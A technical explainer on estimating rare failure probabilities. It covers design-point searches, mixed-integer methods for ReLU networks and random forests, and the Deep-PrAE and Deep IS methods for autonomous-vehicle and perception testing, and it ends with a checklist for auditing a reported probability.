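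Noise inside the simulator needs a different treatment. Treating it as another input gives the right failure probability but adds dimensions. Suppose g = 3 − u + 0.5ε, where the simulator draws a new standard normal number ε in every run. The failure probability is 0.0036. If the analyst averages g over many runs at each u to get a smooth function, the answer drops to 0.00135. Fixing the random seed makes g repeatable, but the answer then depends on the seed. It is 0.00023 if the seed gives ε = 1 and 0.0062 if it gives ε = −1.

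### Searching for every dominating point

Missing a design point can cause a large error even with two inputs and a smooth surface. *FORM-based global reliability sensitivity analysis of systems with multiple failure modes* (2024) uses the function g = 5 − u₂ − 0.5(u₁ − 0.1)², whose surface has design points at distances of 2.91 and 3.09. FORM with both points gives a failure probability of 0.00282, close to the Monte Carlo value of 0.00302. Using only the nearer point would give 0.0018, and using only the further one would give 0.0010.

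Bai, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, describe a search that cannot miss a point if the inputs are normal and the system is a ReLU network or a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees. They look for a set of dominating points such that every failure lies beyond the tangent plane at one of them. In u-space the search runs as follows:

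1. Find the failure point a₁ nearest the origin.
2. Exclude everything beyond the plane through a₁ perpendicular to the line from the origin. This plane is called a cutting plane.
3. Find the nearest failure point in what remains, and exclude the region beyond its plane too.
4. Continue until the solver proves that no failures remain.
5. Sample from an equal mixture of normal densities centred on the points found.

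Each search is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU with input x between a lower bound l and an upper bound h, the output y and a variable z that is either 0 or 1 satisfy

y ≥ x, y ≥ 0, y ≤ x − l(1 − z), y ≤ hz.

If z = 1, these conditions force y = x, and if z = 0, they force y = 0. The network becomes a list of linear conditions with one yes-or-no choice per ReLU. For a random forest, each choice is which side of a split the input falls on. A solver can rule out groups of choices at once, so it can prove that it has found the nearest failure, which a gradient search cannot do.

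Bai and colleagues also prove that the resulting sampling is efficient. They define failure as the model's output exceeding a threshold γ. As γ rises, the failure probability falls exponentially, so the number of samples needed for a given relative error grows exponentially with plain Monte Carlo, but no faster than a power of γ with their mixture. The theorem assumes a piecewise-linear model whose output can exceed any threshold. It does not cover random forests, because a forest's output cannot exceed a weighted average of its trees' largest leaf values, but the search still finds all of a forest's dominating points.

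In Bai and colleagues' tests with two inputs, finding the first point took 0.2 to 0.4 seconds for networks of 150 to 200 neurons, with no clear increase over that range. The estimates agreed with those from uniform sampling but had smaller errors, and the difference in error grew as failures became rarer. In a more realistic test, using gamma-ray telescope data with ten inputs, they added normal noise to one correctly classified observation and estimated the probability of misclassification. The search found 53 dominating points for a forest of ten trees and 217 for a network with two layers of 20 neurons. The confidence intervals were tight with 50,000 samples, even though an equal mixture gives each of the network's 217 points only about 230.

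The number of dominating points can be much larger than the number of design points an engineer would recognise. If a system fails outside a 20-sided polygon around the origin, each side needs its own point. A ReLU network that approximates a curved boundary creates many such sides, and can create many more when it has more inputs. The number of variables in each program grows only in proportion to the network's size, but this kind of problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time bounded by a power of the problem's size.

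### Learning the failure set first

A complete driving system is rarely a ReLU network that a solver can analyse. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* introduces a method, later called Deep-PrAE, that trains a ReLU network to recognise failures of the real system and then searches that network for dominating points. The search is exhaustive only over the learned failure set, so it can still miss a failure region that the network did not learn.

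To guard against this, Deep-PrAE estimates an upper bound. It assumes that failure is monotone, meaning that if one combination of inputs causes failure, so does any combination in which every input is at least as extreme. A safe test at (2, 3) then implies that every point in the rectangle between the origin and (2, 3) is safe. The method adjusts the network's threshold until everything it classifies as safe lies inside such rectangles. The learned failure set then contains the true one, so its probability is at least as high. Sampling from the mixture of normal densities gives an estimate of this upper bound without running the real system again.

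Monotonicity is plausible for a reaction delay, but less so where emergency braking starts only above some level of danger, because a slightly worse situation may then trigger the braking and end more safely.

The first test had two inputs and two dominating points, with a failure probability of 4 × 10⁻²⁴ at the least extreme setting. Deep-PrAE's upper bound was valid at every setting and had a relative error of about 3%. Using the rectangles alone made the bound about 100 times looser and produced far more dominating points (34 instead of two at the most extreme setting). The cross-entropy method settled on one of the two dominating points and reported half the true probability, while reporting a relative error below 1% in part of the range. The paper's theorem about a missing dominating point predicts this kind of unnoticed underestimate.

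In the driving test, one car followed another for 60 seconds while the lead car's acceleration changed at random every four seconds, giving 15 inputs. The following car used the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple formula for keeping a safe distance. At one setting, Deep-PrAE found 42 dominating points, compared with 5,644 for the rectangles. The true value is unknown because plain Monte Carlo produced no crashes. Cross-entropy's estimates again appear too low, because a version of Deep-PrAE that ran the real simulator on its final samples gave consistently higher ones. That version has no guarantee either, and its estimates could also be too low.

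*Certifiable Evaluation for Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems using Deep Importance Sampling*, by Arief, Cen and colleagues, presents a related method, Deep IS, which aims to get closer to the true probability. Deep IS uses the learned set only to choose where to sample, and runs the real system on each sample. The paper tests it on MicronNet, a traffic-sign classifier, with noise on all 1,024 pixels. The table gives the number of samples each method needed for a 10% error and, in brackets, its estimate divided by the Monte Carlo value.

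| Method | Noise of 0.3 per pixel | Noise of 0.2 per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 90,239 (1) | 18,181,798 (1) |
| Deep IS | 44,204 (0.91) | 418,983 (1.02) |
| Deep-PrAE | 21,203 (10.0) | 118,370 (14.3) |

With less noise, Deep IS needed 43 times fewer samples than plain Monte Carlo. Their agreement is less precise than it looks because the reference probability was only about 0.000002. At that rate, 18 million samples would contain about 36 errors, which implies a relative standard error of 17%. Reducing that to 10% would take about 50 million samples.

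Finding the dominating points was the bottleneck. The first 100 took 72 hours, or 43 minutes each, and Arief and colleagues say the full number is much larger. They stopped there, so part of the learned failure set had no sampling centre of its own. They acknowledge that Deep IS has a much weaker guarantee than Deep-PrAE. But Deep-PrAE's guarantee depends on monotonicity, which is hard to justify for pixel noise, so the main support for its upper bounds in this test is the comparison with Monte Carlo.

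### A checklist for a reported probability

1. Find out exactly what counted as failure, which distribution the inputs had and what evidence supports its tails.
2. Count the inputs, including random numbers that the simulator draws. If there are more than about ten, ask where failure begins along 20 random lines parallel to α. If the distances differ much from β, reject the FORM estimate.
3. Ask whether g has kinks, jumps or plateaus. For a ReLU network, ignore any agreement between FORM and SORM.
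4. Check that the final samples came from the original system. A result from a fitted or smoothed version describes that version.
5. Ask how the analyst searched for other design points. Several starting points are the minimum, and only an exhaustive search of the real system can rule out further points.
6. Ask for the largest importance weights and the distance of the nearest failed sample. If a few weights dominate the estimate, or if a failure lies closer to the origin than the reported design point, the analyst should search again.
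7. Ask for a test in which failure is more common. Doubling the standard deviation of every input in u-space halves β, so a problem with β = 5.6 becomes one with β = 2.8, which plain Monte Carlo can check in about 40,000 runs. Disagreement there is a serious warning, while agreement is only partial reassurance about the original problem.
8. Compare the result with any ordinary random tests. If 10,000 of them produced no failure, p_f is below 0.0003 with 95% confidence, whatever the shape of the surface. If several failed, a reported probability of one in a million is wrong.
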